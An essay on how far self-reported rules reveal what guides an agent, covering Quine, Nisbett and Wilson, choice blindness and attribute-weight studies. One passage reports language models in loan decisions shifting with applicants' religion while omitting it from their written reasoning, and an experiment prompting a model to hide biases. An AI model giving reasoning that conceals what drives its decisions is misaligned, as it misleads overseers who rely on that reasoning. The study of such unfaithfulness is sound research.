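# Self-reported rules and observed behaviour as evidence of what an agent follows

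## Stating a rule, fitting a rule and being guided by a rule

People often explain what they do by giving a rule, and so do some machines. A doctor lists the criteria for a referral, a teacher explains why "he go" is wrong, and a language model writes out its reasons for preferring one job applicant to another. Psychologists, linguists, anthropologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all had to decide how far to trust such self-reports. Researchers can also watch what the agent does, see how other people react when someone breaks the supposed rule, or examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The results do not always agree, partly because the word "rule" covers several different things.

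Suppose a colleague asks a loan officer how she decides, and she answers, "I look only at income and debt." An auditor then reviews two years of her files and finds that, among applicants with the same income and debt, she has turned down noticeably more of those who live in certain postcodes.

"Her rule" could mean four things in this story. The *stated rule* is the one she gives when asked, that only income and debt count. The *endorsed rule* is the one she thinks it right to decide by. In her case the two are probably the same, and the auditor's numbers might upset her, but an officer who thinks the bank's policy is too hard on the self-employed can still state it accurately to a customer. Her behaviour *fits* a rule whenever the rule correctly describes it, whatever the cause, so it fits many rules at once. If the postcodes in question all lie east of the river, her files fit both "income,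 debt and postcode" and "income, debt and side of the river". The *operative rule* is the one that causes her decisions, or some structure in her that has the same effect. It could be a small drop in confidence when she sees certain street names, and need not be a sentence in her head.

The auditor's files are not enough to establish which rule guides the officer. If poorer people live in those postcodes, an officer who looked only at income would also turn down more applicants from there. Comparing applicants with equal incomes and debts removes that explanation but leaves others, such as smaller savings. A better test would be to give her the same application twice, some months apart, changing only the address.

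*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on seven language models acting as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers. The researchers made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, collected a yes or no and the model's written reasoning for each application, and examined the pairs where the decision flipped. In one loan pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

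An effect of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged. "Income and debt" might be quite a good summary of what mostly drives the approvals, for both the model and the invented officer, but it is false that only income and debt matter. The study is also lenient, because it counted a factor as mentioned even if the model brought it up just to dismiss it. A model that called religion irrelevant and then shifted with it anyway would escape the count, although its report would be less accurate than one that didn't mention religion.

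### Quine's schoolboys

The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by one in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. In his example the two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they admit exactly the same strings of words as English sentences, though Quine conceded that the real grammars fall short of this at some points. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

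For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. The law of falling bodies fits a falling stone but doesn't guide it. In his example, two English grammars fit the speech of a group of boys, but each guides only half of them. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, though on Quine's view neither guides them, apart from a few rules left over from school.

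Quine then added the stricter condition that a rule guides someone only if that person "knows the rule and can state it". Causation does not require this. Suppose the test with the altered address confirms that the postcode affects the loan officer's decisions. The postcode is then a cause, but she cannot state any rule about it, so by Quine's condition no such rule guides her. The rule she can state meets this condition but does not fit her decisions.

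A person can also state a rule without being guided by it. One of the Danish boys might recite Jespersen perfectly at forty while speaking entirely from habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes a similar point with training wheels. A learner may need them, but a practised cyclist no longer uses them, so proof that someone once learned by a rule is not proof that the rule still guides them.

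### Rules that guide people who cannot state them

Quine was criticizing a view he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers follow rules of grammar, in a sense stronger than fitting, even though almost none of them can state the rules. On this view, two extensionally equivalent grammars would not be equally correct. Speakers would somehow have one of them in mind, and the linguist's job would be to find out which. Quine called this a "midpoint" between rules that merely fit and rules that people knowingly apply. An operative rule that the agent cannot state is a *tacit* rule.

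How much a self-report can show depends on whether this middle position makes sense. If it does not, a rule guides people only if they can state it, and any other rule is just an observer's summary of what they do. The officer could still lie about her rule, or recite one and fail to act on it. But no unstated rule could guide her decisions, so she could not leave one out of an honest answer. The auditor's "income, debt and postcode" would only describe her decisions, as the law of falling bodies describes a fall. If the middle position does make sense, what guides her does not depend on what she can say. Her statement is then one piece of evidence about what guides her, and other evidence can outweigh it.

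Quine asked what would count as evidence for the position, without claiming that it was false. Equivalent grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the sentences a speaker accepts are not evidence for one grammar over another. He thought that asking the speakers would be circular. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which parts are real does not help if the linguists do not yet know what they mean by "real". The objection applies less to the loan officer, because "Would you have decided differently if the address had been across town?" has a clear meaning and her answer can be wrong.

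A second objection concerns the word "knowledge". A cyclist rounding a corner fits a complicated set of equations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nobody supposes that cyclists must know them. Speakers likewise need not know the rules of grammar that their speech fits. Chomsky had described a speaker's competence as knowledge of the language. Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, denied that speakers have any such knowledge of their grammar, though he did not want to call the study of grammar unreasonable. People who know something in the ordinary way have usually thought about it, will assert it if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Speakers rarely meet any of these conditions for the rules in a linguist's grammar.

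The usual opposing argument is about explanation. A chess player who is following the rule that bishops move diagonally moves her bishop that way partly because of the rule, so any account of why she did it has to include the rule. The rule needn't appear in an account of someone whose moves merely happen to fit it. If speakers are like the chess player, something in them must correspond to the rules of grammar and help cause what they say. The argument depends heavily on that likeness, which a defender of the cyclist comparison will not accept.

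The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a more definite version of the middle position, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. Suppose a small system completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have stored each sentence separately with its answer, or it might have one internal component that it uses whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, however the sentence is worded. Its answers on the sentences it has learned could be identical either way. But interfering with the shared component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower together, whereas interfering with one stored sentence changes only one answer. Davies calls the shared component a causal common factor, and on his account a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when such factors match the pattern that the rule describes.

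The same idea applies to the bank. One officer is wary of the east side of the river as a whole. Another, with an identical record, has a separate prejudice against each street there. If both are persuaded that one of those streets has improved, the first may soften towards the whole district, while the second softens only towards that street.

This seems a good answer to Quine's demand for a criterion, at least where someone can interfere with the system and observe what changes. It specifies what it would be for a rule to guide an agent who cannot state it, without settling whether the agent *knows* the rule. It does not show that human speakers are guided by the particular grammars that linguists write. It also leaves open how to describe the component once an investigator has found it, because the description depends partly on the observer's concepts. For example, the officer's wariness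 might be about postcodes, or it might be about poverty and usually triggered by postcodes. Davies thought that neural networks would fail his conditions. Budding argues that current language models can meet a somewhat looser version of them, but regards the evidence that some do as preliminary.

The dispute about grammar has continued. Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, traces the same objection from Quine and Stich in 1972 through John Searle in 1980 to Michael Devitt in 2006, and thinks it rests on a misunderstanding each time. He also finds the idea of tacit calculation in Descartes, who proposed in 1637 that the mind judges distance by unconsciously reasoning, as a surveyor would, from the separation and angle of the two eyes. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, but argues that he did not.

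### Three ways a self-report can be false

Suppose the postcode does affect the loan officer's decisions. Her claim that she considers "only income and debt" is then false, and she could have come to make it in three quite different ways.

She may be insincere, knowing that she marks down the east side but saying otherwise because she would lose her job if she told the truth. A promise of immunity might give her a reason to be honest, or her private messages might reveal the truth.

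She may not know about the pattern, having never noticed it or been shown it. In that case, she repeats the bank's policy in good faith when the colleague asks, and immunity would not change her answer. Seeing the auditor's table might lead her to correct her account, but she would then know about her rule in the same way the auditor does.

Or she may confabulate, giving a sincere but false explanation of her own behaviour based on what seems plausible. An officer who is only ignorant of her reasons can say "I'm not sure why I turned that one down", but one who confabulates always has an answer. She may say she rejected an applicant because his debts were too high for his income, and believe it, though she approved someone with the same figures on Tuesday. She is usually ignorant of her real reasons too, and the invented reason makes this harder for her and her listeners to notice.

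It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent is unaware of the rule guiding it or is leaving that rule out of its report. Claude Sonnet 4's two readings of one debt ratio look like confabulation, but they would look the same if the model had registered the influence of religion and omitted it. Arcuschin and colleagues do not try to decide between these explanations. They note that anyone who relies on the written reasoning for oversight has the same problem whether or not the omission is deliberate. That is a reasonable position for an auditor, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the agent can find out about itself, because an agent that lies about its rule at least has access to it.

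### Correlation and the parts of a language model

Researchers often compare what people say matters to them with what their choices show, and they usually summarise the match with the correlation coefficient, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 means no straight-line relation between them, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. For pairs of numbers x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

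r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Suppose the loan officer is asked to divide 100 points among four features according to their importance, and she gives income 60, debt 40, savings 0 and postcode 0. An analysis of her decisions gives 45, 30, 5 and 20. The correlation between the two lists is about 0.92, which most people would call excellent self-knowledge. Yet she gave no points to postcode, which carries a fifth of the weight in her decisions and is the feature the auditor cares about. A high *r* shows that a report gets the broad pattern right, but the report can still contain one large and important mistake.

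The experiments on artificial agents mostly concern language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next word or piece of a word, and it produces whole answers by repeating that step. It uses a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on huge amounts of text. Nobody writes rules into it by hand, so there is no list of rules to look up.

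A *prompt* is the text someone gives the model to respond to. It can contain a question, a loan application or an explicit rule to apply, and it does not change the model's weights. Experimenters can use a prompt to give a model a rule, then check whether a test detects it. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with the model Gemma 3 27B, instructing it to favour or disfavour certain features. In some cases they told it to do so openly, and in others to keep those features out of its reasoning. Their method detected 85% of the secret biases and never mistook an openly stated bias for a hidden one.

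*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. A developer could fine-tune a model on thousands of loan decisions that penalise one postcode, without ever stating that postcode is a reason. The model might well then penalise that postcode on new applications. The experimenter would have a good idea of what had produced the habit, which nobody has for the loan officer, and could then ask the model what it bases its decisions on.

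*Internal activations* are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains or edits the model. Researchers can record activations, or overwrite them mid-computation to see how the answer changes. Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled a model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence about a landmark's location, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer returned. The pieces that restored the answer were candidates for where the model stores the fact. The team then edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, and the change carried over to differently worded questions about the tower.

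## How well people know the rules behind their own choices

Psychologists usually check what people say about their own choices by changing something in the situation, seeing whether the change shifts what people choose, and then asking them what influenced them. They can't intervene directly on a person's decision process, as researchers can with a model by fine-tuning it or overwriting its activations. The best-known case against trusting people's answers is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed older experiments and added a series of small new ones.

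### Four pairs of identical stockings

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everybody said no when asked directly whether it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident while testing whether the smell of the garments would sway people, which it didn't.

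In results like this, the experimenter knows that something influences a choice because the choices change when it changes. The chooser doesn't mention the influence, or denies that it mattered, and gives some other reason. Outsiders, given only a description of the situation, offer the same reason. Their argument is that the outsiders cannot look into the chooser's mind, so they must be relying on general theories about why people buy stockings or help strangers. If the chooser's answers match the outsiders', she is probably relying on those theories too. Her report then owes nothing to *introspection*, meaning a way of learning about her own mind that outside observers lack, even if she feels she is looking inward.

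The outsiders are essential to the argument because, without them, the stocking study would show only that people sometimes get their reasons wrong, which could also happen if they were introspecting badly.

In another of the studies, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later answered questions. One question asked them to name a detergent, and the target answer was Tide. Across eight such questions, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third said the words had probably affected them. But for some targets nobody claimed an influence, and for others far more people claimed one than the words had probably affected,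 so even the correct answers look like guesses.

People also reported influences that weren't there. In one study, 90 students watched a documentary, and some heard a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson based their comparison with outsiders mainly on an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants judged her on four qualities, then said how much each of the five things had affected each judgment. Observers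 who had not read a file said how such things would affect their own judgments. The researchers then correlated the two groups' average answers with each other and with the actual effects.

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and actual effects (*r*) | Participants' reports and observers' guesses (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
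| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were almost perfect at identifying what affected their judgments of intelligence, but very inaccurate about their other judgments. Observers gave much the same answers in every case, and their guesses about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever, so a participant could get this right without examining her own thinking.

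Nisbett and Wilson argued that an agent's self-report shows special access to its own rule only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows about the situation. The accuracy of the outsider's guess is called the observer baseline. This methodological lesson has held up better than some of their other conclusions.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people's reports about what influenced them should be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. For example, someone who has just been punched by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger.

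### Where the argument is weak

A shopper asked "Why did you choose that pair?" may reasonably take this to mean "What is good about it?" She would then have no reason to mention the stockings' position, which is not one of their merits. If she says that the knit is finer, she is justifying her choice, and perhaps she never meant to list all its causes. This is a fair explanation of why nobody mentioned position unprompted. It explains the flat denials that followed less well, though Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied that position mattered to avoid looking silly.

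They also admit that the influence they manipulated was often only one cause among several, so a person who named something else may have named a more important cause. They say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, and most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect.

The evidence also describes groups rather than individuals. Some shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair even if it had been placed elsewhere, and nobody can tell which ones. The applicant study has the same limitation, because each participant read only one version of the file. On the three judgments where the average report was wrong, people clearly did not have a good understanding of what had influenced them. But on intelligence, where participants and observers were both right on average, the design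 could not have detected a participant who knew exactly how her own reaction differed from the average. Each correlation also rests on only five points, so a single unusual factor could change it considerably.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophy paper of December 2025, raises the more basic objection that the stocking study tests whether people know what *caused* their decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on one without knowing why the comparison came out as it did. This may well defend introspection, but it does little to support using the shopper's answer as evidence of her operative rule, because which rule she followed depends on what caused her choice.

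### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

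Participants caught 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards, raises the figure to at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike had no effect on detection. People who could look for as long as they liked did somewhat better, but even when the faces were also dissimilar, they caught no more than 27% of the switches at the time. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

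Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch scored participants' explanations for confidence, detail and emotion, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for switched ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the face in their hand had. That feature cannot have been why they chose the other face, so these explanations were definitely confabulated, which can rarely be established for a particular person. Others revealed their original choice by describing the missing face, for instance saying that they had liked her smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

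Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's research, which psychologists had often cited but not continued. The 2005 paper raises the radical possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting is what needs an argument. The experiment doesn't show this, because the participants had received false information about what they chose. If people normally work out their reasons by looking again at the face they picked, they will go wrong when someone has swapped the photograph, but otherwise they may often find the feature that really attracted them.

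It seems safe to conclude, more modestly, that the confidence and detail of an explanation do not show whether it is true, since the false explanations in this study were just as confident and detailed as the true ones.

### Running a sugar factory

In the experiments so far, people gave reasons that were wrong. People can also be good at something and have little to say about it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this with simple computer simulations. In the most famous one, the player runs a sugar factory, setting the number of workers each turn and trying to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer calculates the output with a rule that the player never sees:

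P(now) = 2 × W − P(last turn)

Here P is sugar output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns the computer also moves output up or down by 1,000 tons. Ignoring those changes, if the factory made 5,000 tons last turn and the player hires 800 workers, it makes 11,000 tons. If she then keeps the same 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000, which players understandably find baffling.

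Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The instructed players resemble Quine's Danish schoolboy, who can recite grammar rules but doesn't use them when he speaks. Instruction did improve control when players also had to talk aloud as they worked, although talking aloud had no effect by itself.

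Berry and Broadbent also found that the better controllers tended to give worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.31. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (1995), Buchner, Funke and Dianne Berry, one of the original experimenters, suggested that this was because of the situations the questionnaire covered. The correlation had earlier looked like evidence of two separate and even competing kinds of learning, one of them unconscious. The questionnaire asked what would happen in situations from the whole range of the factory's behaviour. A player who quickly gets output to 9,000 tons and keeps it there never sees most of that range, while a bad player sees more of it and learns more of what the questionnaire tests. Among 38 students, those who had seen a greater variety of situations spent fewer turns on target (*r* = −0.40) but answered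 more questions correctly (*r* = 0.37).

Another problem is that the questionnaire tested knowledge of the rule that governs the factory, while the player may be following a much cruder one. Five of the 38 students said that it was important to keep about 900 workers for 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers every turn regardless of the results. These simulated players averaged 10.3 turns on target out of 30, slightly better than the students, who managed between seven and ten. A student who plays this way can state the rule she follows in a few words and still do badly on the questionnaire.

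None of this explains why instruction failed to improve control, and Buchner and colleagues do not refute other evidence for a gap between skill and verbal knowledge. But the sugar factory task is weaker evidence than it first appears that people can't report the rules they use.

### When and what to ask

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that this kind of problem is widespread and that psychologists have credited unconscious influences with far too much. They say a test of awareness should be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. The sugar-factory questionnaire fails on relevance because it covers information that a good player may not have used. The stocking study is fairly immediate, since the interviewers questioned people as soon as they had chosen. Its main weaknesses are that each person chose only once, so the study can't show how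 stable her preference or explanation was, and that people asked bluntly about position may say "no" out of embarrassment.

It also matters whether people have an acceptable way to say they don't know. In *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, participants had to control the state of a virtual avatar and could say what kind of strategy lay behind each response. They attributed about half of their responses to strategies that rest on unconscious knowledge. "Why did you choose that?" is a worse question in this respect because it implies that the person has a reason to give.

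In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued for also changing when people report their thoughts. They held that people can describe fairly accurately what they are attending to at the time. A participant should therefore say aloud whatever passes through her mind as she works, without trying to explain it. If an experimenter asks her for causes afterwards, her answer is less reliable, because she may no longer remember her thoughts and has to infer it. Nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from asking for causes afterwards. They conceded that they had not tested people who had been warned to watch their own thinking or interrupted halfway through.

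Thinking aloud probably wouldn't have revealed that position influenced the shoppers' choices. They might have said that one pair felt a bit rough and another was nicer, but if position never crossed their minds, they wouldn't have mentioned it. Talking may also alter the process it is supposed to reveal. It did so for Berry and Broadbent's instructed players, and *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) likewise suggests that talking can help people control a system. A transcript could then accurately describe something the same person would not have done in silence.

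### Estimating what matters to someone from a hundred choices

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people can say how much they care about each feature of the things they choose between. Its five studies analysed 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else's.

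Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, shown side by side in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, described by users' ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end choosers had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not warn them that they would have to report it.

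An *attribute weight* is a number for how strongly one attribute moves a person's choices. In the standard model, she multiplies each attribute of an option by its weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

She then tends to choose the option with the higher value V, but not always:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. A is therefore worth 0.715 and B is worth 0.48. The number β measures how consistently she follows these values, and with β at 4 she picks A about 72% of the time. If her two weights were swapped, she would usually pick B.

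A single choice reveals very little about the weights, but a hundred choices with varied combinations of attributes narrow them down a lot. A computer can search for the weights that best explain all the choices. Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

People don't always weigh everything up, so the researchers also fitted three shortcuts. A person might base the choice on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These combine into six possible methods, including full weighing. Only 40% of people used full weighing, but older studies had assumed that everybody did, which probably made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was.

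After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average *r*, everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
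| Average *r*, without single-attribute choosers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average *r*, three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row of correlations excludes people who used a single attribute, because someone who looks only at size can score close to a perfect 1 just by saying so. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, as did 15% of those choosing films, but excluding them lowers the averages only slightly. The third row shows that people were not merely good at naming the attributes they had ignored, although the average for films drops to 0.42.

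These figures were higher than decision scientists expected on average. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The highest prediction was 0.80, given by three people.

People were less accurate about their method of choosing. More than half identified it wrongly, though as a group they did better than guessing, which would be right one time in six. People can apparently know what they care about but know much less about how they turn that into a decision.

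Individuals' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of this variation. How reflective or insightful people rated themselves on questionnaires did not predict their accuracy. Someone's belief that she knows her own mind is therefore little reason to trust her report.

The sample may somewhat overstate how well people know their own rules. The researchers dropped 177 of the 900 choosers they had recruited, for reasons that included failing comprehension questions and giving incoherent answers about which direction an attribute counted in. The comprehension check seems reasonable, but excluding people for incoherent answers comes close to removing them for reporting badly.

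### What the observers could work out

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, an *r* of 0.80 doesn't prove that people know their own rules until outsiders have tried to answer the same questions. Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one chooser from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, had to click the button the chooser had clicked each time, and then answered the same questions about the chooser. The researchers paid observers, but not choosers, for accuracy.

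The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

An average of 0.63 is still quite high. For homes, an attentive stranger could match much of the accuracy that looks like self-knowledge, so judging by the 0.80 alone would give introspection too much credit. But the choosers were still more accurate than the strangers, which Nisbett and Wilson had predicted they would not be.

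The source of the choosers' accuracy is harder to establish. A chooser might know from experience that she hates small homes and infer from that how she chose in the experiment. An observer who doesn't know her couldn't do this. If that were the whole explanation, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have reported more accurately, but they didn't. Observers with backgrounds similar to their chooser's should also have done better, but the similarity made almost no difference. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation but don't consider the alternatives ruled out. They suggest changing how people choose in a way those people couldn't predict, then checking whether they can report the change. Such experiments are easier with language models, and other researchers have since used the same weight-reporting design on them.

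The baseline also depends on who the observer is. The observers here were ordinary people trying to keep track of a stranger's hundred decisions. A computer given the same decisions would have beaten both groups, since the researchers got the "right" answers by analysing those decisions by computer. So the result shows that choosers know more about their weights than another person can easily work out, but not that asking them is better than analysing what they did.

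### Which influences people can report

The two bodies of results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern different influences. Morris and colleagues asked about nine labelled attributes that participants saw in a table and that anyone would accept as reasons for renting a home. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences such as an item's position on a table or a word learned earlier. The newer study could not have found that sort of position effect, because it shuffled the order of the attributes and the sides on which the homes appeared, dropped anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, and never asked about order or side. A participant could report all nine weights perfectly and still lean slightly towards the home on the right without lowering her score.

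Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts high accuracy about labelled attributes, since such influences are noticeable and plausible. Only the gap between choosers and observers counts against the theory, and it allows for some of that gap, because Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their intentions and of what they were attending to. Someone who decides at the fifth choice to pick the bigger home every time can remember deciding it. Nisbett and Wilson would say that she knows an intention and not a mental process. This distinction hardly matters for finding her operative rule, because either way she knows something relevant that an observer has to guess.

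People seem to report best on features of the options that they looked at, regarded as reasons and used repeatedly, especially if they deliberately decided to use them. They report poorly on the effects of the order or position of items, earlier experiences that bring an answer to mind, and the presence of other people. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that bystanders are less likely to help someone in distress when more people are around, and that they persistently deny that the others made any difference. People also make the opposite mistake, reporting that a plausible background condition, such as the noise of a power saw, influenced them when it did not.

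People sometimes recognise that two of their reactions are linked but mistake which one caused the other. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but students who saw the cold version found them irritating and insisted that the irritation had made them dislike him.

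The invented loan officer's postcodes fall between the two kinds of influence. An address appears on every application, as the size of a home does in the table, so she could notice herself reacting to it. But she would not accept it as a reason, and she might prefer not to know that it affected her. Morris and colleagues expect self-reports to be less accurate in social choices because people may be motivated to stay ignorant of their biases or to keep quiet about them. Their figures come from choices about homes and films, where people have little to hide.

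## Why observed behaviour alone does not fix the rule

If people's accounts of their own rules are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to look at their behaviour instead. Morris and colleagues recovered people's attribute weights from a hundred choices per person, but they had designed those choices so that the attributes varied in many combinations. An auditor reading old loan files can't control which combinations appear.

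### Diagnostic cases

Suppose the loan officer sees only whether each applicant's income is high or low and whether their address is west or east of the river. In her old files, everyone from the west has a high income and everyone from the east has a low one. She approved all the applicants from the west and none from the east. The rules "approve if the income is high", "approve if the address is in the west", "approve if both are true" and "approve if either is true" all fit this record.

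| Applicant | "High income" | "West side" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, west (in the files) | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Low income, east (in the files) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| High income, east (not in the files) | approve | reject | reject | approve |
| Low income, west (not in the files) | reject | approve | reject | approve |

Ten thousand more files like those in the top two rows would still fit all four rules. The bottom two rows are diagnostic cases, which are cases where candidate rules predict different behaviour. If the officer rejects a well-paid easterner, only "west side" and "both" remain possible, and her decision on a badly paid westerner then rules out one of them.

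The number of rules that fit the files grows very quickly with the number of features. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of applicant, and a rule can approve or reject each kind, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible rules. Five features give 32 kinds of applicant and more than four billion rules. If the files cover 20 of the 32 kinds, 12 remain open, and 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit every decision the officer has made. Most of them are bizarre, and the auditor rules them out using her expectations about how loan officers think, which she did not get from the files.

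An auditor can learn much more if she can send in invented applications, because she can create the missing cases. She will need several of each, because a real officer is not perfectly consistent. She can test only the features she has thought of, so she could mistake a reaction to applicants' surnames for a reaction to their addresses.

Some pairs of rules have no diagnostic cases. Suppose the tests favour "both". The officer might check the income and look at the address only if the income is high enough, or she might check the address first. These procedures give the same verdict on every possible application. To tell them apart, the auditor has to observe something other than verdicts, such as which page the officer opens first.

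### Addition and quaddition

The officer's two features allow only four kinds of case, so the auditor can test them all, but a rule like addition covers infinitely many cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a famous puzzle on such rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules.

Suppose every number a schoolgirl has ever added was smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that, if she means by "plus" what she has always meant by it, she should have answered 5. Perhaps she has been using the word for a different operation, *quaddition*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives in Kripke's notation:

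x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions which operation the girl meant. Her old exercise books can't settle this, because addition and quaddition give the same answer to every problem in them. The number 57 is used only for convenience. Everyone has only added numbers up to some size, and the sceptic can define quaddition to differ from addition beyond that size.

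She might reply that she had in mind a general method for adding x and y, which was to count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count all the marbles. But she has only counted heaps of a limited size. By "count" she could have meant "quount", which differs from counting in exactly the cases where quaddition differs from addition. If she explains "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

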